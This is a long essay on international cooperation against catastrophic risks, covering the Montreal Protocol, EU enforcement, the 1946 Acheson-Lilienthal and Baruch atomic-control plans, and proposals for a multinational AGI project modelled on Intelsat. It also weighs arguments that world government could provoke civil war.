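How much a few powers can achieve on their own depends on how countries' efforts combine. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguishes three ways they can combine. Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The world gets 16 if the efforts add up, 9 if only the largest counts, and 2 if the smallest decides the result.

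| Type | What decides the result | Example | Effect of one holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The largest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | None, if another capable state acts |
| Summed effort | The total | Protecting the ozone layer | Depends on the holdout's size |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Preventing the release of an engineered pathogen | May undo everyone else's work |

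Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, which applies these types to threats to human survival, classes asteroid defence as a best shot. One country could save everybody, and a rich one would have ample reason to if it knew an asteroid was coming. Countries would still be tempted to wait for someone else to pay, but a modest cost-sharing agreement would mostly solve that problem. Somin's argument fits summed efforts best, because a few large countries account for most of the total.

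When the outcome depends on the sum of countries' efforts, cooperation is harder if disaster lies beyond a threshold that nobody can locate. If everyone knew that one more tonne of pollution would bring disaster, each country would see that its own restraint was decisive. When the threshold could be almost anywhere, a little cheating adds only a little to the risk, and every country can reason the same way. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2012), announcing a seminar by Barrett, described countries setting a collective target that was too weak, pledging less than it required, and then doing less than they had pledged. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, finds circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that all would have been better off avoiding. A government with authority over all countries would not need each one to believe its own contribution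 was decisive.

Weakest links are harder to judge. Hirshleifer found that free riding should be less of a problem with weakest links than with summed efforts, and most of a problem with best shots. If each person is responsible for a stretch of a sea wall, they know that a gap in their own stretch will flood everyone, including them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for Hirshleifer's ordering in the laboratory.

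Countries cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The disease had to be eliminated everywhere, but every country wanted to be rid of it, and richer countries helped poorer ones to vaccinate. Polio has lasted much longer in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and distrust have kept vaccinators from reaching some children. A world government might have the same trouble reaching them.

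But Hirshleifer's result assumes that everyone wants the wall to hold. A state that secretly develops a biological weapon may want everyone else to keep the ban while it breaks it. Barrett (2007) classes agreements about what states ought not to do as mutual restraint, a separate category from weakest links. A ban on a dangerous weapon can combine the problems of both, because every state has to comply and each has a reason not to. The major powers could make such an agreement among themselves and still have to coerce a small country that refused to join.

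For some technologies, a small group of countries could at least gain time. If the United States and China paused AI development together, they could accomplish a good deal at first, but Scher and colleagues estimate that they would need other countries to join within a couple of years.

### The Montreal Protocol

Agreements have worked best at protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every country has since joined. Almost 99 per cent of the controlled substances are now out of use, according to a UN-backed assessment cited in The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*.

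The atmosphere is responding slowly because the chemicals last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their levels over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In September 2026 the hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade according to ABC News (2026), but the US agency NOAA (2026) attributed this to the weather and said that the long-term recovery was still on track.

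The Montreal Protocol's designers had to stop countries from staying out and taking over the banned trade. They used trade restrictions as the penalty, because resuming CFC production in retaliation would have damaged the ozone layer that protects every country. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the main controlled substances from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Later bans covered products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators. Members also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-members and refuse new subsidies for those exports. A non-member could escape the trade bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway, so the penalty was aimed at those that kept polluting.

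The bans gave countries a reason to join and discouraged factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more, according to Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules. The bans hurt non-members more as membership grew, because non-members had fewer countries left to trade with. Members lost little by imposing the bans, so the threat was believable. Poorer countries received extra time to comply and money from a common fund, much like the side payments in the theory.

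The members also gave themselves a way to tighten the rules without writing a new treaty. They have to seek consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can speed up the cuts for any substance already on the list, provided that the two-thirds includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive notice. Originally, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, records that the London Amendment of 1990 replaced that requirement with the two separate majorities. This stopped large consumers from blocking a decision merely because of how much they consumed.

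In 1987 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed only to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Within five years they had agreed to a complete phase-out in richer countries by 1996, except for essential uses. This was about as fast as one could expect from a world legislature. The members have always reached consensus, so the protocol's majority-voting rule has never had to override a refusal, though it may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise.

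The majority's power has limits. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The WMO counts 164 ratifications, so more than thirty of the treaty's members are not bound by the amendment. A member can also withdraw from the whole treaty with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

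The original agreement also exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from space could together delay it by up to a decade. A world government might have made the same exemption, because the problem was a mistaken estimate of the leaks rather than anyone's refusal to obey.

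The Montreal Protocol shows that sovereign states can bind themselves to majority decisions and put pressure on countries that refuse to join, though its circumstances were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the chemicals it restricted, substitutes were within reach, and no country needed CFCs to defend itself.

### The European Union

The European Union goes much further than the Montreal Protocol in making its members obey rules they dislike. In two cases in the early 1960s, the Court of Justice held that European law overrode conflicting national law and that individuals could rely on it in national courts. A government that breaks the rules may therefore lose in its own courts. If it still refuses to comply, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

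The European Union has collected fines from a member state without using force. In October 2021 the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds that Poland was due to receive. The Polish parliament abolished the chamber the following year, though the new arrangements did not end the dispute. The Union could punish Poland because Poland wanted EU money and access to the EU market. Hamilton's choice between courts and armies leaves out this source of power.

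Large members have been harder to discipline. In 2003 France and Germany both ran larger budget deficits than the euro's rules allowed. Finance ministers from the member states voted to suspend the procedure that could have led to penalties, and two years later governments loosened the rules. Any treaty regime whose strongest members judge one another may have the same trouble enforcing its rules against them.

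Britain left the European Union nearly three years after giving formal notice, at some economic cost, but the Union did not collapse and no other member has left since. Strong rules can coexist with a right to leave if membership is valuable enough, although a departure would be far more alarming if it freed a state from limits on nuclear or biological weapons.

The Union's example helps least on security. Foreign and defence policy still depend largely on unanimous decisions, and the Court has almost no authority over them. France has kept its nuclear weapons. Most members also belong to NATO, so for decades American military power has reduced their need to worry about one another. The Union's courts may work as well as they do partly because NATO had already reduced the fear of war between the members whose disputes they hear.

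### When survival is at stake

In both of these successes, countries did not have to fear being destroyed if others cheated. A country that kept the Montreal rules while its neighbour cheated risked some lost trade and a thinner ozone layer, but one that disarms while its neighbour secretly builds a decisive weapon may have no chance to correct its mistake. Treaties outside trade and finance have also been less successful, on average, than these two examples.

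Fearon uses two gunslingers to illustrate the problem. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Expecting to meet again does not help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate.

The repeated game can include this danger. Suppose that cheating has a probability q of giving the cheater a permanent victory, worth 5 a year. If the attempt fails, both sides build from then on and get 1 a year. The agreement now holds only if d(1 − q) is at least 1/2. At d = 0.8, it breaks down once the chance of victory exceeds 37.5 per cent. Above 50 per cent, it breaks down however patient the two sides are.

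Higher stakes can also strengthen an agreement. Suppose an unrestrained race is so dangerous that it is worth −10 a year to each side, and being left behind by a victorious rival is worth −20. The other payoffs stay the same. At d = 0.8, cheating is now worthwhile only if its chance of permanent victory is above about 83 per cent, because failure would start a race that is very bad for the cheat too. The result depends on how the gain from winning compares with the loss from a failed attempt. The threat to race must also remain believable. If an unsafe AI system would probably destroy everyone, a government that caught a rival building one would gain nothing by building another, so it would need a different penalty.

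Surprise attacks raise a similar problem. In Fearon's model, peace cannot last if striking first, instead of second, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined damage war would do to both sides, measured as a share of what is at stake. Suppose that damage is 20 per cent for each side, and a state would win 80 per cent of the time by striking first but only 30 per cent if its enemy struck first. The advantage of 50 points exceeds the combined damage of 40, so no settlement would remove the temptation to attack. Bostrom's "safe first strike" would be such a case.

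Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. European leaders overestimated the advantage of attacking in July 1914, but even they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. Fearon thinks it more likely that the advantage of striking first narrows the range of possible deals and so makes other quarrels harder to settle.

A state may also fear what an honest rival will do once the rival becomes stronger. The rival might promise an equal share of everything today but demand more in ten years, and no one could hold it to its promise. Tingley finds that in this situation, caring more about the future makes conflict more likely, because the weakening state has more to lose by waiting. This is the opposite of the result in the simple repeated game. A world government with a secure monopoly of force could guarantee the equal share. A treaty could do so only if it slowed the shift in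 power or left the weaker side with some means of defending itself.

Designers of a treaty can apply the same principle to cheating. They can ban the early steps towards a weapon as well as the weapon, so that a state that breaks the rules still needs a long time to finish one. They can also let members keep enough force to deter an attack until inspection has proved reliable. If a decisive weapon takes five years to build and inspectors can expect to find the work within one year, the other members have time to stop the cheat or catch up. Such inspection may expose a state's defences, a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled. If a state could build the weapon secretly in a few months and its rivals needed a year to respond, the promise of future cooperation would protect nobody, and Hobbes's argument would be the stronger one.

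## The case for common authority over one technology

States could also try to slow down anyone who breaks an agreement. If a weapon depends on a few rare materials or industrial plants, they could hand those to a body they own jointly and keep their sovereignty over everything else. No country could then build the weapon without first taking something that belonged to all of them. A group of American officials and scientists developed this idea for the atomic bomb in 1946, and some writers now want to apply it to advanced AI.

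### Why inspection looked hopeless in 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three business executives. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

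The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. A country that wants atomic power does much of the same work as a country that wants bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what a lawful operation was for. One plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check individual workers as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were employed.

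Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would take a job as dreary as inspection. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon be unable to recognise a new kind of plant. But their main objection was rivalry. Countries that were allowed to mine uranium and run reactors would build up both, partly as a military reserve. Their neighbours would notice and fear being cheated, which would itself be a reason to start a secret programme.

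The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. A country that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have to find the mine, which is much easier than proving intent. The Authority's geologists and engineers would do much of the inspecting in the course of their regular work.

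Everything less dangerous would stay in national or private hands, including radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors. Barnard and colleagues also hoped to let countries run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations, that denaturing is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was. The Authority would therefore have needed to control more of the industry than the consultants expected.

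The plan also relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that controlling uranium was enough to control the bomb. The consultants acknowledged that their task would have been vastly harder if clay or iron had worked as well.

### What a country would gain by seizing a plant

Each of the Authority's plants would have to be in some country, and that country's army could seize it. Barnard and colleagues thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token, so they did not expect to prevent this by force. Russell, by contrast, had wanted his atomic authority to have enough troops to hold every plant.

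The report proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries so that no one had a decisive share. If one government seized what was on its territory, the others could do the same on theirs. Everyone would know about the seizure at once and have time to react, because the government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to matter in a war, according to the report's text as reprinted on the website Famous Trials.

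The arrangement gives countries similar materials, but some may be better prepared to use them. Suppose a country and its rivals each need 12 months to turn a seized plant into an arsenal, and the rivals take two months to decide to follow. They finish two months behind. If the first country secretly built its bomb workshops beforehand and needs only four months, its rivals finish ten months behind, which might be enough for it to win. Countries with no plant on their soil would have to hope that an ally had one.

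Even if the scheme worked as intended, a seizure would start a nuclear arms race with about a year's notice. That is much better than a surprise attack, which is what the consultants claimed to protect against. A world government with a secure monopoly of force would also prevent the race.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority in the plan but objected that the report did not mention punishment. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left the subject out to avoid implying that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

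In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946) wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He also wanted to lift the Security Council veto in such cases, saying "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

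Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a ban, and within three months of its taking effect they would destroy their bombs, which only the United States had. They would settle the details of control afterwards. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The following February, Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals came from a wish to keep a monopoly (*Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947).

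Both plans required the other side to go first. The American plan would proceed in stages, beginning with a survey of the world's uranium, and the United States could keep making bombs until some later stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop after the survey, having given up very little.

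The two sides argued most about the open veto, though it may have been the least important issue. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no UN vote would stop them. This seems right if the violator was a great power. Removing the veto would have mattered more if the violator was a small country protected by a great power, because the other countries could then have imposed lawful penalties over the protector's objection.

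On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. By then the two sides' stated positions had moved closer together. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishment was the only major point of disagreement, and that Gromyko accepted majority voting for day-to-day inspection. Stalin had approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies the month before, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers.

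But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and never slowed it. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and had known that Truman would not give up his either. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it was dead. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have failed for any of several reasons. American leaders wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as a threat in themselves, and many in Washington expected the American monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

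The United Nations dissolved its commission in 1952, and five years later a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began work on partial measures. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, argues that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than targeted enforcement. That is a fair reading of the politics, but it doesn't show how well the Authority would have worked, because nobody built it. The talks failed because the leading country would not give up its lead and the other would not agree to stay behind. The United States and China could easily reach the same deadlock over AI.

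Europe adopted common ownership of nuclear material, but in a very diluted form. Under the Euratom treaty, the Community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil industries. The companies that hold the material may keep it on their own sites and use it as they like, subject to safeguards. This legal title would not slow a government that decided to take the material. The 1946 plan would have done more because the Authority's own staff would have run the plants.

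### Deudney's third option

The political theorist Daniel Deudney has given the most developed argument that states do not have to choose between anarchy and a world state. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he traces a long tradition of republican thinkers who feared both, since anarchy leaves states free to attack one another and nothing restrains a single ruler. Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members and their common institutions can all check one another, and none can act alone on matters that could destroy the rest.

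Deudney argues that how much restraint people need depends on how easily they can destroy each other. Villages a week's march apart could live without a common government, but that became too dangerous once weapons and transport improved. Nuclear missiles have put the whole planet in the position a single country was in several centuries ago. Deudney concludes that states need to bind one another more tightly than before, especially over nuclear weapons. He thinks they can do this without creating a central power with a monopoly of force, which he says they should fear.

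Deudney's main historical example is the American union between 1787 and 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system. The states gave up the right to make war and conduct foreign policy, but they kept their militias, and the federal army was too small to conquer them. He points out that the union Hamilton helped to create was much looser than an ordinary state for decades.

The example also shows how such an order can fail. In the winter of 1860–61, seceding southern states seized the federal forts and arsenals on their territory, many of them almost unguarded. The federal army had about 16,000 men, most of them posted in the west. The union survived because the remaining states raised its largest army yet, in which about two million men served. Mutual restraint had lasted for more than seventy years before it broke down over slavery, which several members cared about more than the union.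 Among nuclear powers, a war to restore the union would probably be too destructive to fight.

Deudney's argument works best against the view that only a sovereign can restrain states, but it offers less guidance on how to design restraints that hold in the worst year. The plan for an Atomic Development Authority was one attempt to design them. It relied on dividing the means of destruction so that nobody could use them quickly. Recent plans for a joint AI project aim to do the same with computer systems.

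### An Intelsat for AI

Several writers have proposed that governments build the most advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop advanced AI while a moratorium barred everyone else from doing so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories in several countries, so that if one laboratory failed or misused the technology, the others could counter it.

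Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the most specific plan in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It argues that the usual comparisons, with the wartime Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, are misleading because people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce. It proposes Intelsat as a better model. Governments founded that organization in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites.

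Intelsat started with a small group of countries and let others buy in. Comsat, an American company, held about 61 per cent at first. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The United States agreed to share satellite technology, in which it was well ahead, and later to give up its majority. Forethought calls this a proof of concept for a multilateral project in a strategically important technology.

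In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* set out a detailed plan for an organization founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join but would not be a founder. The organization would own the AI systems and hire one or more companies to build them. Members would need its approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, a limit that would change as methods improved.

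The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

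These limits on American power are weaker than they look. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count left their shares out, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. Only the rule that six of the nine founders must agree would still restrain it, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that rule. Enforcing the agreement also counts as a major decision, and the other members could never reach two-thirds without the United States, so it could veto any penalty against itself. Baruch rejected such a veto in 1946, but it would probably be much harder to persuade Washington to accept a plan without one.

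The proposal therefore relies on physical safeguards against a member that tries to take the technology for itself:

- Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, all with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use.
- The project would encrypt the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founder a part. Unlocking them would take the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

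Countries outside the project would have incentives not to train frontier models of their own. Those that did not would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that did train them would lose all trade in AI. Checking what outside countries were doing would raise the same problems as verifying any national AI project. Forethought presents all of this as work in progress that is probably wrong in its details.

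Intelsat gives some reason to think the United States might share ownership, but less reason to think a shared project could keep control of a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 set up a rival, Intersputnik, which took some business from Intelsat's members. A rival superintelligence could harm the members of a shared project much more.

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, is a less encouraging precedent. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at one of the project's Dutch subcontractors, copied the designs and took them home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. Splitting the encryption keys would protect an AI project's weights against a similar theft, but a government that left the project would still take home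 engineers who knew how to build the next system.

### Could the authority hold its technology without an army?

An authority that could defeat a great power in battle would need forces larger than any great power's. It could then impose its will on any issue, and the limits on its remit would depend on its own restraint. Thomas Schelling made a similar point about an international police force. So if the authority needs an army, common authority over one technology becomes full unification.

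Barnard and colleagues avoided this by making seizure slow and conspicuous. Their solution works only if the stolen technology takes a long time to become useful, the other members keep the means to respond, and a small head start is not decisive. Uranium plants in 1946 met the first condition, at least by the consultants' estimate, and the great powers' own armies met the second. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting the third, since a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from having more of them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI levels off in this way.

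AI also looks worse on the first condition. A trained model is useful as soon as someone can run it. Splitting the keys protects the weights in storage, but a data centre has to unlock them, or something equivalent, to run the model. A government with soldiers in the building and months of secret preparation would have a good chance of copying them. Even if the kill switches worked and the weights stayed locked, the government might still have the chips and staff to train a new model. The other members would have only as much warning as that training took, which might be a few months for a country that already knew the method. The 1946 plan promised a year or more.

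They would also need a way to use the time. Forethought lists threats other countries could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone, from withholding chipmaking machines to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and the same threats might deter it from seizing a shared project. Withholding machines would limit the chips a country could make in future, but it would keep those it already had. Strikes on American territory would risk nuclear war. The project would be much better protected against a smaller member such as the Netherlands, which could not hold out against all the others for long.

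An authority without an army can add real safety when the technology is slow to use, and how much it adds depends mostly on how long that delay is. Because the authority still relies on its members to punish a seizure, it is an especially strong treaty regime.

### Would authority over AI stay limited to AI?

The 1946 consultants could confine their Authority to one industry because uranium had few other important uses. A country that gave up its mines could still run its own schools, farms, factories and army. But AGI, as Forethought defines it, could do nearly all the work in all four. A body that owned AGI would decide what the systems were allowed to do, how much to charge for them and who could use them, and countries that depended on the systems would find those decisions hard to refuse.

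The military difficulty is worse, because a sufficiently advanced AI could design weapons, break into computer networks and plan campaigns, so its owner might not need a conventional army to overpower a state. The proposal includes a promise not to use AI against other countries' sovereignty because the project might be able to do so. If the project built superintelligence well ahead of everyone else, it could become a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with a single country making the everyday decisions. Forethought defends giving the other members a say in only a few matters, arguing that this makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic, but it would also leave them with few ways to object if the project's powers grew.

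Governments could try to keep the authority narrow by drawing a line between dangerous and safe activities, as the 1946 consultants did. The authority might own only the largest training runs and leave smaller models, and most uses of AI, to countries and companies. The line would need frequent adjustment. The consultants expected the same of theirs, but they could at least tie it to uranium, which a country has to mine. Compute is the nearest equivalent for AI, since few companies can make the most advanced chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount that a given capability requires. Each time the line moved down to keep up, the authority would take over work that had been safe for others to do.

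An authority that only enforced a ban, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would more easily stay within its limits because it would own no powerful system for a member to seize or its own officials to misuse. But its inspectors would have to recognise new methods in a field where they did no advanced work themselves, which is the problem the 1946 consultants warned about.

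## The case that unification would add little or do harm

A world government with a secure monopoly of force would end war between states, because only one state would be left, but the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz doubted that it would end war altogether. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he called the prospect of world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". Other critics have asked what kind of army could police regions as large as China or the United States, and what anyone could do if the only government on Earth went bad.

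### Wars inside one state

Waltz reasoned that a central authority has to be strong enough to protect its members from one another. But the stronger it is, the more each member stands to lose if a rival controls it, and the harder each will fight for control. Governments would still compete under a world government, but for control of it rather than for allies and weapons.

Waltz also pointed out that the most destructive wars of the hundred years after Napoleon's defeat took place within states. He cited estimates of up to 20 million dead in the Taiping rebels' war against China's Qing dynasty from 1851 to 1864. The American Civil War killed about 600,000 people by Waltz's figure, and more by recent estimates. The Crimean and Franco-Prussian wars, the best-known European wars of the period, probably killed fewer than a million people each.

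The century from 1815 to 1914 suits the argument unusually well. According to *The Past and Future of War*, great powers were at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and 71 per cent of the time in the eighteenth, but only 29 per cent of the time between 1815 and 1914. *19th-Century International System* describes a long list of European problems that diplomats settled after 1815, when war on the continent almost disappeared for a time. Two world wars then followed in just over thirty years. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, or 3 per cent of the world's population. The Taiping civil war killed 20 million, a little under 2 per cent of a much smaller population. The worst wars between states and the worst civil wars have therefore been on a similar scale.

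Since 1945 civil wars have been far more common than wars between states, and they have killed more people in total. Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin counted 127 civil wars from 1945 to 1999, with at least 16.2 million deaths, and 25 wars between states, with about 3.3 million battle deaths. In 2022 the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region caused more battle deaths than Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one government, nearly all of them inside a single country. But the Peace Research Institute Oslo, using the same data, estimated that the war in Ukraine accounted for about 76,000 of that year's 129,000 battle deaths.

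None of these totals measures what happens when one government rules both sides of a possible war. Russia and Ukraine are a partial test, because both belonged to the Soviet Union until 1991. They fought no war on today's scale while they did, although Ukrainian insurgents resisted Soviet rule for years after 1944. But a single government can prevent a war and still do more harm than the war would have done. In 1932–33 the Soviet government's policies caused a famine that killed at least 3.5 million people in Ukraine, probably several times as many as the present war has killed.

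Defenders of world government can reply that effective states do pacify their territory. Murder rates in western Europe fell by a factor of ten or more between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, and many historians partly credit courts, police and the disarming of private armies. Fearon and Laitin's results also support this reply. They estimated that a very poor country had about an 18 per cent chance of civil war breaking out within ten years, compared with 11 per cent for a middle-income country and 1 per cent for a rich one. They think poverty matters mainly because poor governments have weak police and armies. Once they allowed for income, ethnically diverse countries were no more likely than others to have civil wars. The world's diversity may therefore be less of an obstacle than critics assume.

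A new world government would take over the wars already under way in places such as Sudan and Myanmar, along with the weak local governments that cannot stop them, so it would not start out as a rich, well-policed country. Planners tend to overlook such places. Bloomfield (1963), in *International Force in a Disarming—but Revolutionary—World*, complained that schemes for complete disarmament concentrated on a great war between two superpowers and neglected small conflicts, unclear enemies and local policing.

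A world government would also take over the United States, China, Russia and India, which pose the opposite problem because each has a working administration, a tax system, a large arms industry and millions of people who might fight for it. Most rebels have to build these things while a government hunts them, but a former great power could rebel with all of them in place, as the American South did on a smaller scale in 1861. Fearon and Laitin's figures are of little use in judging this danger, because no country in their data contained several former great powers.

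On the other hand, rebels against a world government would have no foreign backers. Outside money and weapons have kept many civil wars going, including those in Syria and Sudan, and Hamilton expected foreign powers to help any state that defied its league. Under full unification, a rebel region could get help only from other regions willing to rebel too.

China has the longest experience of anything comparable to world government. The kingdoms of the Warring States period fought one another almost constantly until Qin conquered the rest in 221 BC. Later dynasties kept the peace over a vast area for generations at a time, but when their rule broke down, as in the An Lushan rebellion of 755 and again in the 1850s, the wars were enormous. If a world government followed that pattern, large wars would become rarer but not smaller. That would still be an improvement, provided the wars did not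 involve weapons that could end civilization.

### What a world army would threaten

In the early 1960s the United States formally proposed something close to a world army. Under its plan for general and complete disarmament, countries would disarm in stages while a United Nations force grew until no state could challenge it. Bloomfield wrote in the *Foreword* to a 1963 journal issue on the subject that the policy called for "limited world government (without labeling it that)". He suspected that Western governments had adopted it without fully understanding what it implied.

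In the same issue, Thomas Schelling (1963), in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, discussed how a world force would deal with large industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons and could build them again. He did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy for such a force. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had enough difficulty finding strategies for themselves, even though they knew who their enemies were. He had raised some of the problems three years earlier in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which *Daedalus* later reprinted (Schelling, 2005). There he asked whether anyone would believe a world authority's threat of massive retaliation, whether its weapons would be open to surprise attack, and whether its members could agree on a terrible decision when the provocation was small.

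If every country disarmed and the United States then started making atomic bombs, the world force could threaten to bomb the factories. The chemist Harold Urey, who had worked on the wartime bomb, considered this case in 1945. *Atoms for Police* (Musto 2020), a history of proposals for a nuclear-armed United Nations, reports that he thought such an attack would kill a very large number of innocent people and unite the whole country against the organization. American leaders could make the same calculation and conclude that the force was bluffing. An invasion would be a more believable threat only if the force had an army big enough to occupy a continent.

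A third possibility, suggested by Schelling, is to station the force inside the large industrial countries in advance, so that it could seize key sites before a government had time to rearm. Marshall (1965), in *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, thought this far more practical than Louis Sohn's idea of basing the force on islands such as Malta and Iceland. Islands would be easier to defend, but they are far from the factories a government would use to rearm. A garrison in Ohio or Guangdong would be close to those factories, but local forces could surround it.

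The force would have to plan for whichever strategy it chose. Schelling observed that some contingencies were so sensitive among NATO's members that the alliance could not acknowledge them, let alone plan for them. The planners of a world army would have to prepare for war against its own largest provinces, probably alongside officers from those provinces. As Marshall reports, Schelling also thought that the choice of strategy would become a central issue in world politics. A force trained to garrison industrial regions would threaten different people from one trained to bomb them, and each region would lobby for the version it had least reason to fear.

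### Whom it would recruit

Soldiers in a world army might have to fight their own countries, and the usual answer is to mix nationalities. Clark and Sohn, for instance, would have limited any one country to 3 per cent of the troops and kept citizens of the twelve most populous countries out of the top command. With so few Americans in the ranks, the army would be less likely to split if it had to put down an American revolt. But Americans would then see an army of foreigners, under foreign commanders, sent to subdue them.

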